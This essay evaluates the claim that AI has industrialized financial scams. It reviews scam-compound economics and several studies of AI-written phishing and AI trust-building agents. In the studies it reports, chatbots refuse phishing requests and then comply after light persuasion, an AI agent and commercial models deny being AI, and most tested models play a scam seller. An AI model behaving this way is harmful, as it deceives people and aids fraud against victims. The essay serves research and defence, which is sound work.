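# The Thomson Reuters Institute's claim that AI has industrialized scams

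## The report, its claim and its evidence

The Thomson Reuters Institute published *Deception in the AI Age 2026: Understanding, preventing & fighting financial scams* in November 2026. The report is based on interviews with 13 fraud experts. Its central claim is that AI has industrialized scams, turning them into automated, high-volume operations.

The crimes are mostly old ones, such as shops that never ship, callers who pretend to work for a bank, and online romantic interests who offer investment tips. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that about 15 million Americans lost money to a scam in 2025. Scammers now have newer tools, including large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write a scammer's messages and keep up a conversation. Other systems produce deepfakes, which are video, images or audio that pass for a real person. Criminals clearly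 use these tools, but it is harder to say how much difference the tools make. The Institute has given one of the stronger answers.

The Thomson Reuters Institute describes itself as "the research and insights arm of Thomson Reuters", a company that sells information and software to lawyers, accountants, compliance departments, governments and the media. It says that it puts out more than 400 publications a year, that it draws on more than 10,000 research respondents, and that its research is rigorous and unbiased. Thomson Reuters launched it under the heading "Insights, Thought Leadership & Engagement", where "thought leadership" is a marketing term for publishing that improves a company's reputation among potential customers.

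Searches for the report's full text found only its title and subtitle, so the reasoning below comes from the Institute's dated articles.

### How the claim took shape

Rabihah Butler, who manages the Institute's content on risk, fraud and government, wrote three of those articles, and their language hardens over twelve months. In February 2025 AI was mainly an aid to forgery and good grammar. Butler (2025), in *2025 Predictions*, listed convincing fake identity documents, altered video and better-written emails, then spent at least as long on how banks could use the same technology to catch fraudsters. By November the criminals had "industrial-grade tools". Butler (2025), in *Scams aren't just fraud*, described organized networks, some of them working from compounds in Southeast Asia, with deepfakes, cloned voices and phishing that AI could tailor to each target. (Phishing messages pose as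 a trusted sender to obtain a click, a password or a payment.)

The claim appeared in full in February 2026, when Butler (2026) wrote in *AI-powered fraud* that AI "has industrialized deception", that invented identities get past traditional checks, and that scammers talk real customers into moving their own money without setting off any security control. The argument relies on two interviewees. Michal Tresner, chief executive of the company ThreatMark, said that fraudsters use language models to write convincing material and to automate attacks "at unprecedented scale". Tresner also said that in a campaign, criminals first set up or take over mule accounts (bank accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on), then use automated phishing kits to harvest personal data. Sara Seguin of the company Alloy said that banks were seeing "a measurable increase in AI-enabled financial crimes", but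 the article contains no measurement of this increase.

In June a fourth article, *Breaking down silos to counter multi-vector AI-enabled fraud risks* (Woods, 2026), widened the claim again by attributing an acceleration in "speed, scale, and success rate" to technology. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of trust*, a companion piece to the report, presents victims as people who respond normally to engineered manipulation.

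Butler's wording changed considerably between February 2025 and February 2026, but the articles added only new interviewees, with no new measurement of AI's part in scams. Others were already using similar language. Before the report appeared, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, the industry body behind *The Industrialization of Deception*, was predicting that 2026 would be the year scams changed for good. *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?* (Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues, 2026), by consultants at Boston Consulting Group, came out in June, four months after Butler wrote that AI "has" industrialized scams. It agreed that generative AI had already led to more fraud, but predicted that the industrialization would come later, through AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. Unlike that forecast, Butler's claim should already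 be supported by evidence of what scammers are doing now.

### Fraud, scams and "industrialized"

"Every scam is a fraud, but not all fraud is a scam," Butler wrote in a November 2025 article. Fraud covers any dishonest conduct for gain, including logging into someone's bank account with a stolen password. It becomes a scam when the deception works on a person, as when a caller persuades the account holder to make the transfer. Ayelet Biger-Levin, whom Butler interviewed for the article, defined a scam as social engineering that gets someone to disclose personal information or send money to a criminal. *ScamGPT* (2025), a primer on generative AI and fraud, defines the term almost the same way but adds that the victim acts willingly.

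Sources still differ on which borderline cases count as scams. Gallup counts only people who were "deceived into losing money", and leaves out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless somebody tricked the victim personally. So a man who gives his identity number to a fake government website but loses no money is a scam victim under the definition in *ScamGPT*, but Gallup does not count him.

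Much of the Institute's evidence concerns synthetic identities, invented people with forged or generated documents whom criminals use to open bank accounts. When a forged passport gets through an automated check, nobody has been persuaded, so the forgery is fraud but not a scam. It can still contribute to scams indirectly, since Tresner says that such accounts are often used to move stolen money. But a rise in forged passports would not by itself show that scammers are deceiving more people.

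"Industrialized" is looser still. In ordinary use it suggests high volume, divided labour, standard tools, a low cost for each attempt and some automation, and the Institute's writers add that the attempts work more often. For testing, the claim comes apart into five:

1. Volume: scammers make more attempts, or reach more people, than they used to.
2. Automation: software now does work that a person had to do before, such as choosing targets or answering them.
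3. Division of labour: separate people or firms specialise in finding victims, talking to them, supplying the tools and moving the money.
4. Cost per attempt: each message, call or false identity costs the scammer less.
5. Success rate: a larger share of attempts ends with the victim paying.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Because the claim names AI, it also requires that AI caused the change. Scam centres, where large staffs work in shifts, already had a division of labour before generative AI arrived, so a well-organized scam operation today proves little about AI's effect.

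The cost of a scam attempt can fall without its success rate rising. A sponsored article in The Independent reports a finding from *Harvard Business Review* that AI-written phishing works about as well as messages by human experts and costs over 95 per cent less. Taken at face value, that is a large change in cost and none in success rate. A scammer's expected gain from one attempt is the chance of success times the sum taken, minus the cost of trying. If one recipient in 10,000 pays $1,000, to use invented numbers, each message brings in ten cents on average. The scheme loses money at twenty cents a message, but at one cent it makes an average profit of nine cents. Cheaper attempts can therefore increase the volume of scam messages even if the success rate stays the same or falls.

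The Institute's articles give one set of figures on the success rate. Woods reports that almost 43% of detected fraud attempts on financial institutions use AI and that 29% of those succeed, but credits both numbers only to "estimates". Even if they are right, they cannot show that AI makes fraud more successful, because there is no success rate for attempts without AI to compare with the 29%. They also leave out fraud that nobody detected, which presumably includes some of the most effective. And they cover fraud against institutions, which includes the forged passports as well as the scams.

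Volume is not the easiest of the five to check, although it appears to be. In November 2025 Butler wrote that nearly one adult in four had lost money to scams, citing a figure of 22% from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. The alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), issued with the fraud-detection company Feedzai, gives 23% for losses within the past year, based on a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets. A year later the alliance surveyed 58,900 adults, again in 42 markets, and its *Global State of Scams* (2026) reported 9%.

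The two figures do not show a trend, because the Global Anti-Scam Alliance rebuilt its questionnaire between the surveys. If they did, the share of people losing money would have fallen by about three-fifths in the year when AI was supposedly industrializing scams. The alliance's *Measuring What Matters* explains that respondents now pick from a list of scam types they have met, say whether they interacted with the scammer, and only then say whether they lost money. Those who report larger losses must confirm them, and the analysts discard contradictory answers and most losses greater than a household's yearly income. The new figure is probably the better one. Gallup found that 6% of American adults were scammed out of money in 2025, and that 24% had been at some point in their adult lives. The Institute's November article used "nearly one in four" as its main statistic on how common scams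 are. That matches Gallup's lifetime figure but now looks much too high for a single year.

### What thirteen interviews can establish

Interviews with practitioners are good evidence that something happens. If one bank investigator describes in detail how someone used a forged document to open an account, then such documents exist and sometimes work, and a twelfth investigator telling the same story adds little. Interviews are also a good way to learn how a scam works. Someone who has traced stolen money through a string of accounts knows the order of events, which victims don't see. Tresner's remark that campaigns begin with the mule accounts, for example, would be hard to get from a questionnaire.

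The 13 interviews don't establish how often scams involve AI. Suppose the Institute had picked the 13 at random from everyone who investigates fraud, and all of them agreed that AI had industrialized scams. If a fifth of the profession disagreed, a random draw of 13 would still be unanimous about one time in eighteen. Random selection is also a favorable assumption, since organizations rarely choose interviewees that way. Even a random sample would measure investigators' opinions rather than the share of scams that involve AI.

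Gallup interviewed 20 victims or members of their households and surveyed a probability sample of 5,173 adults. Its percentages all come from the survey, in which 17% of scams began with a purchase on a website and 15% with a phone call. The interviews conveyed how the deception felt to victims. One woman, cheated by callers posing as a veterinary clinic, recalled that "they had the perfect answer" to every question. Neither her account nor the survey can show whether the callers had a good script, a gift for talk or a language model suggesting the replies, because victims do not see the scammer's side of the conversation.

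Trends and causes are even harder for practitioners to judge. An investigator who handles twice as many AI cases as last year may be seeing twice as many crimes, or may have better detection software or have learned what to look for. The growth of AI also coincided with other changes that help scammers. *ScamGPT* points out that most financial tools are now digital services, connected through obscure vendors and a mix of websites and apps. It also warns of the "blistering hype" around generative AI. Rising losses could therefore have several causes, and a practitioner's view of which matters most is an informed guess.

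On some points, especially automation, the answer can depend on which experts are selected. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who runs a team at TD Bank that studies and disrupts criminal groups, showed the software that scam operations use: a dashboard, daily targets, a record of each victim's progress from first message to final payment, and an assistant that suggests the next reply. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), a second-hand account of the talk, Huber insisted that these tools do not automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming". According to the same account, many of those people are trafficking victims who face punishment if they miss their quotas.

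Tresner, by contrast, describes automated attacks at unprecedented scale. The two may be describing different crimes, since a phishing kit can run with little attention, while a months-long false romance has needed somebody at the keyboard. Huber's talk is strong evidence of a division of labour but rather weak evidence of automation. A panel of 13 people who shared Huber's view would probably also have called scams industrialized, but they would have meant the division of labour rather than automation.

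### Who the experts work for

Most of the people Butler interviewed sell protection against the scams they describe. ThreatMark sells fraud detection to banks, Alloy sells identity and fraud checks, and Biger-Levin created ScamRanger, a product for stopping scams before they happen. Butler's first article includes the statistic that 97% of organizations have trouble verifying identity, which comes from a survey by Ping Identity, a seller of identity software. ThreatMark is also the client behind the sponsored article in The Independent, which opens with the warning that AI is "rewriting the fraud playbook". FF News carried a summary of a report by another vendor, Vyntra, that moves from AI-aided fraud networks to the need for real-time behavioural analytics. In February 2026, Tresner advised banks to shift to behaviour-based detection, which ThreatMark sells.

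Thomson Reuters sells CLEAR Investigate, an AI tool for investigations. Its white paper for corporate investigators, *Human judgment, AI speed*, cites INTERPOL on the profits of AI-aided fraud, describes an "AI-driven wave of fraud", quotes two satisfied early users, and ends with an invitation to learn about the tool.

Everyone who sells a defence against fraud has some reason to call the threat new, large and too much for existing controls, and hardly anyone is paid to say that it is much the same as last year. Thirteen interviews would correct for this only if several of the interviewees had nothing to sell. The Institute does sometimes consult people outside the industry. Catherine Woods, who made one of the boldest claims, belongs to the network of experts of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organization, so a commercial motive cannot explain everything.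 A commercial motive also doesn't make the Institute's claim false. A firm that watches for fraud at many banks may notice a new method before any single bank does, and a vendor whose warnings never came true would presumably lose customers.

### The case for listening to practitioners first

A good argument for the interview method is that practitioners see cases long before they appear in statistics. Gallup found that 79% of victims told at least one organization about the scam, most often a bank, but only 13% told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's latest survey, 3% of adults had reported a scam to the authorities, and 9% had lost money to one. Official figures therefore cover only a small part of the record, and they arrive late. Survey figures also take time, and Gallup's count of scams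 in 2025 came out in June 2026.

Dismissing practitioners' testimony as anecdote would also have meant missing an earlier warning. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued an alert about deepfakes, particularly fake identity documents that criminals were using to get past banks' checks. Butler quoted it three months later. The agency's evidence was "an increase in suspicious activity reporting by financial institutions", meaning reports from bank staff who had seen something odd, rather than a survey.

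The reply is convincing about new methods but much less so about amounts. Reports can rise because there is more crime or because staff are more alert, and the agency itself wrote only of "suspected" deepfakes. AI's role is even harder to judge in scams in the strict sense, because a bank can examine a forged document, but the messages that persuaded a customer are usually on the customer's phone. The fraud team sees a payment and hears the story afterwards. Unless somebody recovers the scammer's software or one of the workers talks, it is largely guesswork whether a person or a language model wrote those messages.

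## How scams became an industry before generative AI

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from inside Southeast Asian scam operations between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the rest included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Their accounts give a rough date for AI's arrival. Language models became the operations' main tool for producing text only in 2024, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers began asking about AI systematically in late 2024, so they may have missed some earlier use. Still, generative AI probably contributed very little to what the industry had built by the middle of 2023.

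### Inside a scam centre

The largest scam centres are walled compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers came for jobs that didn't exist and cannot leave. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) traces the payments that sustain these compounds, using research from the first half of 2024. Recruiters collect a fee from the job seeker and another from the compound for each person they deliver. Compounds also sell workers to one another. Many workers get little or no basic pay, though some earn a commission on what they steal. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a charge for "breathing seaside air". Managers also overcharge workers for food and medicine, deduct the cost from their wages, and use the resulting debt as a reason to hold them.

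Running the compounds is a separate business from running the scams. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes KK Park, a 210-hectare site in Myanmar near the Thai border that held about 30,000 people in November 2024. A different company managed each of its six zones, and scam syndicates leased or bought space inside them.

A typical scam run from such places is romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, in which scammers slowly build a relationship with a victim and then steer them into a false investment. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 260 of them (87%) found victims and won their trust. The other 40 or so were managers, who also handled the technology, the money laundering and the final theft.

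A new worker receives a persona, such as a successful woman in the beauty trade, and a playbook of dialogue to copy and paste. In the first few conversations, the worker has to find out the target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or stay doubtful, because the next stage takes weeks or months of daily messages. Workers must meet quotas under threat of violence.

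Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker must hand the conversation to a senior specialist. The specialist introduces a fake trading site, lets the victim withdraw some early "profits", presses for larger deposits, and invents fees or account problems when the victim tries to take the money out. Managers can follow all this in customer-tracking software like the kind Eric Huber showed at Black Hat.

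Such an operation is already industrial in most ordinary senses, with divided labour, standard tools and high volume. Its playbooks let it train people with no experience and rely less on natural charm. The work looks so easy to automate because most of the staff spend their days on scripted text.

Scam groups also divide labour outside compounds. In Colombian prisons, Amerhauser and Goodwin found units in which one or two guards oversee a cell-block boss and up to six inmates who make the calls. In one approximate breakdown, the chief takes 50% of the profit, the cell-block boss 20%, the owner of the phone 15%, the caller 10% and the person who collects the money outside 5%. The money rarely stays in one account for more than five minutes. In 2025, the researchers found no evidence that these groups used AI.

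### Buying the parts of a scam

Scammers can also buy or rent much of this organisation ready-made from other criminals, a trade known as fraud-as-a-service. The tools and services on sale include phishing kits, contact lists, scripts, customer-tracking software, fake trading sites and money laundering. A Chinese trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading site, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

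Contact details are even cheaper. Amerhauser and Goodwin report a list of 100,000 German phone numbers on sale for as little as €5. A seller of full personal profiles of 100,000 Germans wanted €500,000, or €5 per person. At these prices, a full profile costs 100,000 times as much as a phone number, no doubt partly because it is also useful for identity theft.

Renting reduces the money and skill a beginner needs. Someone who builds a scam operation from nothing has to steal the data, write the software, train a team and learn to launder money before the first victim pays, while someone who rents can leave each job to a specialist who serves many customers. Launderers keep a percentage of the money they move, as Amerhauser and Thill explain, so a beginner pays them nothing upfront. Le (2026), in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, quotes an estimate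 by the Vietnamese scam investigator Ngo Minh Hieu that starting a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, or under $270 a worker.

None of these goods requires a language model, but most of the prices date from after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show what the same goods cost before it. AI is now sold alongside them, which makes its separate effect hard to see. In March 2024 the international police organization INTERPOL (2024) said that AI, cryptocurrencies and phishing-as-a-service together let people run professional fraud campaigns without advanced technical skills. Two years later its secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, spoke of "the industrialization of fraud", nearly the Thomson Reuters Institute's phrase. According to INTERPOL (2026), he attributed it to AI, cheap digital tools and closer collaboration between criminals, without ranking the three.

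### Growth before and after 2023

Much of the scam industry's spread came before generative AI. *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* (2026), from Humanity Research Consultancy, reports that by 2017 the Chinese government claimed that Chinese and Taiwanese nationals had set up scam operations in at least 40 countries. Internet calling had made this possible. Amerhauser and Goodwin point out that the cost of calling overseas largely confined telephone scams to one country until internet calling removed that cost.

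The scam workforce was also very large, probably in the hundreds of thousands, before language models became routine. In August 2023 the UN human rights office said that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and another 100,000 in Cambodia might be working in scams under force, according to Global Issues' *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality across SE Asia* (2023). In February 2026 the same office put the number of workers across Southeast Asia at 300,000 or more, according to UN Geneva (2026). The later estimate covers more countries and isn't limited to forced workers, so the growth between the two dates is unknown.

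Scam centres continued to spread geographically after 2023. INTERPOL (2025) counted trafficking victims from 66 countries in scam centres by March 2025. It described West Africa as a possible new hub, although three-quarters of the victims had still gone to Southeast Asia. The latest trafficking report from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) adds cases in Latin America and South Asia, according to Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026).

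Losses seem to have grown much faster than the workforce. UNODC estimated that scams took $18 billion to $37 billion from victims in East and Southeast Asia in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Its estimate for 2025 was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, at least three times as much according to RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026), though the later figure also includes Australia and New Zealand. AI could have caused this part of the growth because language models arrived in the compounds during the same period, but cheap services also spread and new sites opened then.

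### The crackdowns of 2025 and 2026

Governments have also acted against the compounds directly. A crackdown in Myanmar in early 2025, which China had pushed for, freed around 7,000 workers, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. That is less than a quarter of the number living in KK Park alone a few months earlier. In October 2025 SpaceX reportedly cut off more than 2,500 satellite internet devices that compounds in Myanmar were using. By January 2026 KK Park was almost completely destroyed. However, Amerhauser and Goodwin cite experts who considered the effort largely for show, and new compounds had appeared further inland.

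Cambodia's campaign was larger. Between July 2025 and August 2026, by the government's count, police raided 624 sites and detained nearly 30,000 suspects, of whom 3,477 went into pretrial detention. The authorities also deported more than 58,000 foreigners. They arrested and extradited two alleged leaders of the scam trade, Chen Zhi and Li Xiong, and parliament passed a law with sentences of up to life in prison. At the end of August the government announced that no compounds remained. In ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), the anti-trafficking consultant Mark Taylor flatly denied this. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese charity, was more hopeful, saying that calls from trafficked people had fallen drastically but had not stopped.

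Amnesty International had already questioned the campaign in June. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) reported that Amnesty had identified 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier. AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reported that the government had intervened at only 24 of the 86. The increase may not mean more scammers, because Amnesty also saw signs that large compounds were splitting into smaller operations. The count also cannot refute the claim made in August, because it dates from April.

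Later evidence is harder to reconcile with the government's announcement. In late October, Le found that a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia still carried apparent advertisements for scam work, some of it in other countries. That month, police in Thanh Hoa, Vietnam, charged 88 foreigners who had allegedly run romance scams from a rented hotel since June, using equipment and data brought from Cambodia. The police said the group took in nearly $2 million. Sri Lankan police had arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of the year.

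Humanity Research Consultancy distinguishes such outposts, each run by a single leadership team, from compounds, where a landlord rents space to many gangs. An outpost needs only a building and an internet connection, so raids on compounds can break up the landlords' business but leave many of the scammers free to start again. Taylor told Le that Cambodia had mostly arrested forced workers and avoided the owners, who were now trying to rehire stranded workers for their experience.

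### Whether AI is replacing the workers

Police raids ought to make automation more attractive, because syndicates don't have to house software and don't lose it when police free their workers. Gressel and colleagues expected this pressure to push the syndicates towards full automation. In their interviews from late 2024 and 2025, however, nobody described a fully automated scam, or even a fully automated trust-building stage. All 34 insiders from that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, but as a tool for human operators. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. That comparison is at least a year old, and the researchers expected falling prices to reverse it.

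Scam centres still seem to be recruiting heavily. In July 2026 the UN migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into Asian scam centres, with false advertisements aimed at educated English speakers, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). One of the October advertisements that Le describes asked for a "real model" to work on "European love stories". Such recruits usually appear on video calls with victims, a job that deepfakes are supposed to do. Le also reports that more workers now seem to be volunteers, some with CVs listing the markets they have targeted and the teams they have run.

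This evidence has a gap, because researchers learn about scam centres from people who worked in them, and a fully automated operation would have no trafficked workers to escape and describe it. The interviews can show that many operations still depend on people, but they would probably miss the ones that don't. Continued hiring also doesn't rule out a large effect from AI. If software lets each worker handle more victims, each worker earns more for the boss, who may then hire more people.

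### An industry created or an industry sped up

Scam centres had large staffs and international reach before language models were in common use, so AI did not create that industry. It is quite possible, though, that AI "industrialized" scams further by removing bottlenecks. Dividing UNODC's losses by the UN's workforce figures gives $80,000 to $170,000 per worker in 2023 and $290,000 to $380,000 in 2025, the sort of jump that removing a bottleneck would produce. This calculation is at most weak evidence, because the losses and headcounts cover different places, many scammers work outside the compounds, and cheap rented services could have had the same effect.

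How much AI adds depends on what was limiting scammers before, and language was plausibly one limit. The overseas operations that China counted in 2017 mainly targeted Chinese speakers, whereas workers now use language models to write to victims in Spanish, Arabic or Italian. But compounds were already trafficking people who spoke the victims' languages, so AI's contribution may partly be to make multilingual scams cheaper. Recruiters still look for English speakers, which suggests that AI has not made these workers unnecessary.

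Other steps may still be bottlenecks. In all 145 interviews, Gressel and colleagues were told that senior specialists handled the final theft, because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work. Software that doubled the number of trusting victims would not double the amount stolen if the same few specialists had to deal with all of them.

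## Messages and conversations written by AI

A scammer's first message has to get a reply or a click. In a longer scam, the conversation that follows has to build enough trust for the victim to pay. Language models can write both, and researchers have tested how well they do it.

### First contact

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, and doing it by hand is slow. The attacker has to search for the target, rule out other people with the same name, read what turns up, choose a sender the target might hear from, and write a message that fits. For example, a conference invitation might work on a biologist but probably not on an electrician at the same university.

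Language models can now do each of these steps. Software collects public pages about the target, and a model condenses them into a short profile, picks a pretext and writes the message in the target's language. The personal details were already public, and a patient criminal could always have written a good letter to one professor, but with a model the same criminal can write thousands of different letters in a couple of days.

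*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test, though the models it used are now old. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email filters let it through, and 12% clicked its link. In the other groups, the click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the tool's work before sending.

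The tie in 2024 is weaker evidence of rapid progress than it looks. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 people, emails by GPT-4 had reached click rates of up to 44%, while emails written by humans using psychological techniques had reached 79%. But the 2024 study had only 25 people to a group, so the margin of error on each 54% is about 20 percentage points either way. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts sent everyone in their group the same email about research jobs, while the AI tool wrote a separate email for each person.

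In the experiment, the AI's profiles of its targets were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The researchers also did the same research and writing by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes each. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the experiment. It reports the same number of participants and the same click rates, so its later date does not mean that anyone had tested newer models.

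Older people are a more typical target for scammers than students. Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone. About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked, and four of the nine emails got no clicks.

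For comparison, Reuters cited the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of test emails. The Reuters figure is about twice as high, but it is a share of people, each of whom received several emails, while Proofpoint's is a share of emails. The rate per email in the Reuters test may therefore have been no higher than Proofpoint's. The volunteers received no phishing emails written by people, so the test also cannot show whether AI did better than a person would have. It does show that popular chatbots would write the emails. Most refused when the reporters made the purpose plain but complied after light persuasion, and a request that failed in one session could succeed minutes later in another.

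### A larger test in 2026

The largest test of AI-personalized phishing so far had less favorable results for AI. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. They searched the web for each person's email address and found public information on about half. For most of those people, language models wrote a profile, chose a fictional sender and composed an email, which took about 45 seconds per person. For 100 others, picked at random, a senior security researcher did the same work by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two to write the email. Everyone else got a generic email, either a human-written password notice or an AI-written survey invitation.

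The AI's personalized emails had a click rate of 10.0%, against about 4% for each generic email. The researcher's personalized emails reached 24.2%.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization "almost triples the click rate". Part of that gap, however, comes from who received which email. Only people with public information could get a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who seem to click less in general. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Averaging the published rates for those 600 gives a fairer comparison:

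| Type of email | Staff without public information | Staff with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human author | 4.0% | about 5% |
| Generic, AI author | 3.2% | about 7% |
| Personalized, AI author | none sent | 10.0% |
| Personalized, human author | none sent | 24.2% |

Among comparable people, AI personalization multiplied the click rate by between 1.5 and 2. This range is approximate because the 600 people clicked only about 35 times in total.

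More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the AI's personalized emails, about half the rate for everyone else. When given a lot of material, the models tended to paraphrase it and stray from the facts, which made the emails vaguer. People with the longest profiles may also be more careful with email.

Two factors probably explain the human researcher's surprising lead after the tie in 2024. This time the human tailored every email individually, as the AI did, and the AI models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. A criminal might prefer such models because no AI company can monitor their use, but they are far weaker than the best commercial models of 2026. In a small side trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. Czybik and colleagues therefore treat 10% as a lower bound, particularly since the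 university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The university also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which would normally make the test too easy, but the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tried it.

Neither experiment shows how a leading model of late 2026 would compare with a skilled person. Such tests are rare partly because deceiving people with details of their own lives is hard to justify. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails that AI models built from social-media data, cited "substantial ethical concerns" and asked participants to rate the emails rather than recording who clicked.

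AI can be useful to a scammer without matching a senior security researcher's click rate, though. The researcher spent nearly 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. At 45 seconds an email, one graphics card could write about 930 in that time, which would get about 93 clicks at a 10% click rate. AI's clearest effect on first contact is therefore on volume, since it makes tailored messages worth sending to people who were never worth half an hour of work. Its effect on the success rate depends on how the scammer wrote messages before. The rate would probably rise for someone who used to send mass spam, but it might fall for someone who used to employ a skilled writer.

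All of these experiments also measured clicks on a link, not payments. Two of them took place around universities, where an email from an unknown academic is not unusual. Many consumer scams begin differently. Romance-baiting often opens with a text to a "wrong number", which needs no research because the scammer can learn about the target later by asking. Some gangs use models to produce many variations of that greeting, but Gressel and colleagues class this among practices that fewer than 35% of their insiders described.

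### A week of conversation

Scam workers use AI much more once a target has answered. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI and found three routine uses: workers had ChatGPT rewrite their drafts in a particular style, such as that of an "upper-class professional", translate text, and suggest replies to victims' messages. In these routine uses, a person still copied text from one window to another. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A few insiders had seen trials in which one worker used AI to keep up several conversations at once.

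To find out whether that person was necessary, the researchers made an AI agent to build trust on its own. They recruited 36 volunteers, mainly through one university. Four took part in a pilot and another ten dropped out, which left 22. The researchers told the participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each a day for a week. One partner was a person and the other was the agent, but the participants believed both were people.

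The human and AI partners both followed a seven-day plan for gaining trust. The researchers took the plan from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but the conversations stayed platonic. The human partners had six hours of training. The AI agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Its software stored notes on earlier days, sent replies at a human pace and restarted conversations that had lapsed.

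After the week, participants filled in questionnaires about each partner. They gave the AI higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020), where p is the probability of a gap at least that large if the partners were equal. The AI also scored higher on reliability and trust in online communication, but those gaps were not statistically significant (p = 0.076 and 0.085). Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one said talking to it was "almost addictive".

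Some participants had moments of doubt, but the agent denied being an AI, and most of them believed it. It could forget someone's name and recover with an apology. In a separate test, three commercial models with the same instructions denied being AI every time the researchers asked. When the researchers told participants that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Several participants may instead have half-noticed earlier and seen no reason to object because they had nothing to lose.

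On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 10 of the 22 participants (46%) and the human with 4 (18%).

This is the study's most striking result, but it is weaker evidence than the trust scores. Everyone received both requests, so only people who agreed to one and refused the other count towards the difference. If all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the AI, the probability rises to 7%, above the 5% at which researchers usually call a result significant. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, under different pretexts, so some people may have refused the human because they didn't want a puzzle app.

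The human partners were not scammers either. They lacked months of practice and were not working under threat of violence, and the researchers accept that real scam workers might have done better. The agent may have won partly because it was always attentive and had nothing else to do, but it would have the same advantage in a real scam.

Agreeing to try a free app is very different from sending one's savings to a trading site. This matters less than it might seem, because a specialist handles the theft in romance-baiting, and an experiment on trust-building tests roughly the right part of an ordinary worker's job. The instruction to keep talking is a bigger problem, because a real target can stop replying on the first day, and presumably most do.

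The safest conclusion is that by 2025 an AI agent could do a novice scammer's job for a week, and that few of the people it talked to would realize it was an AI. A study would need more than 22 participants to establish whether the agent does the job better than an experienced worker.

### Ten models and a delivery fee

A more recent experiment used current models but no human victims. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested a simpler scam, in which someone offers free furniture on a site such as Facebook Marketplace, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, had ten models play the seller. Each model also played the buyer, in one of four versions ranging from credulous to guarded, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

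The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the conversations, or 61%, usually by the third turn. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused the role all 120 times, and Meta's Muse Spark stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations.

The payments are weak evidence about persuasion, because the buyers' instructions specified what would make them pay. For example, a "cautious" buyer would agree to pay half in advance, and the sellers were instructed to offer that to anyone who hesitated. When the seller followed its instructions, this buyer paid 92% of the time.

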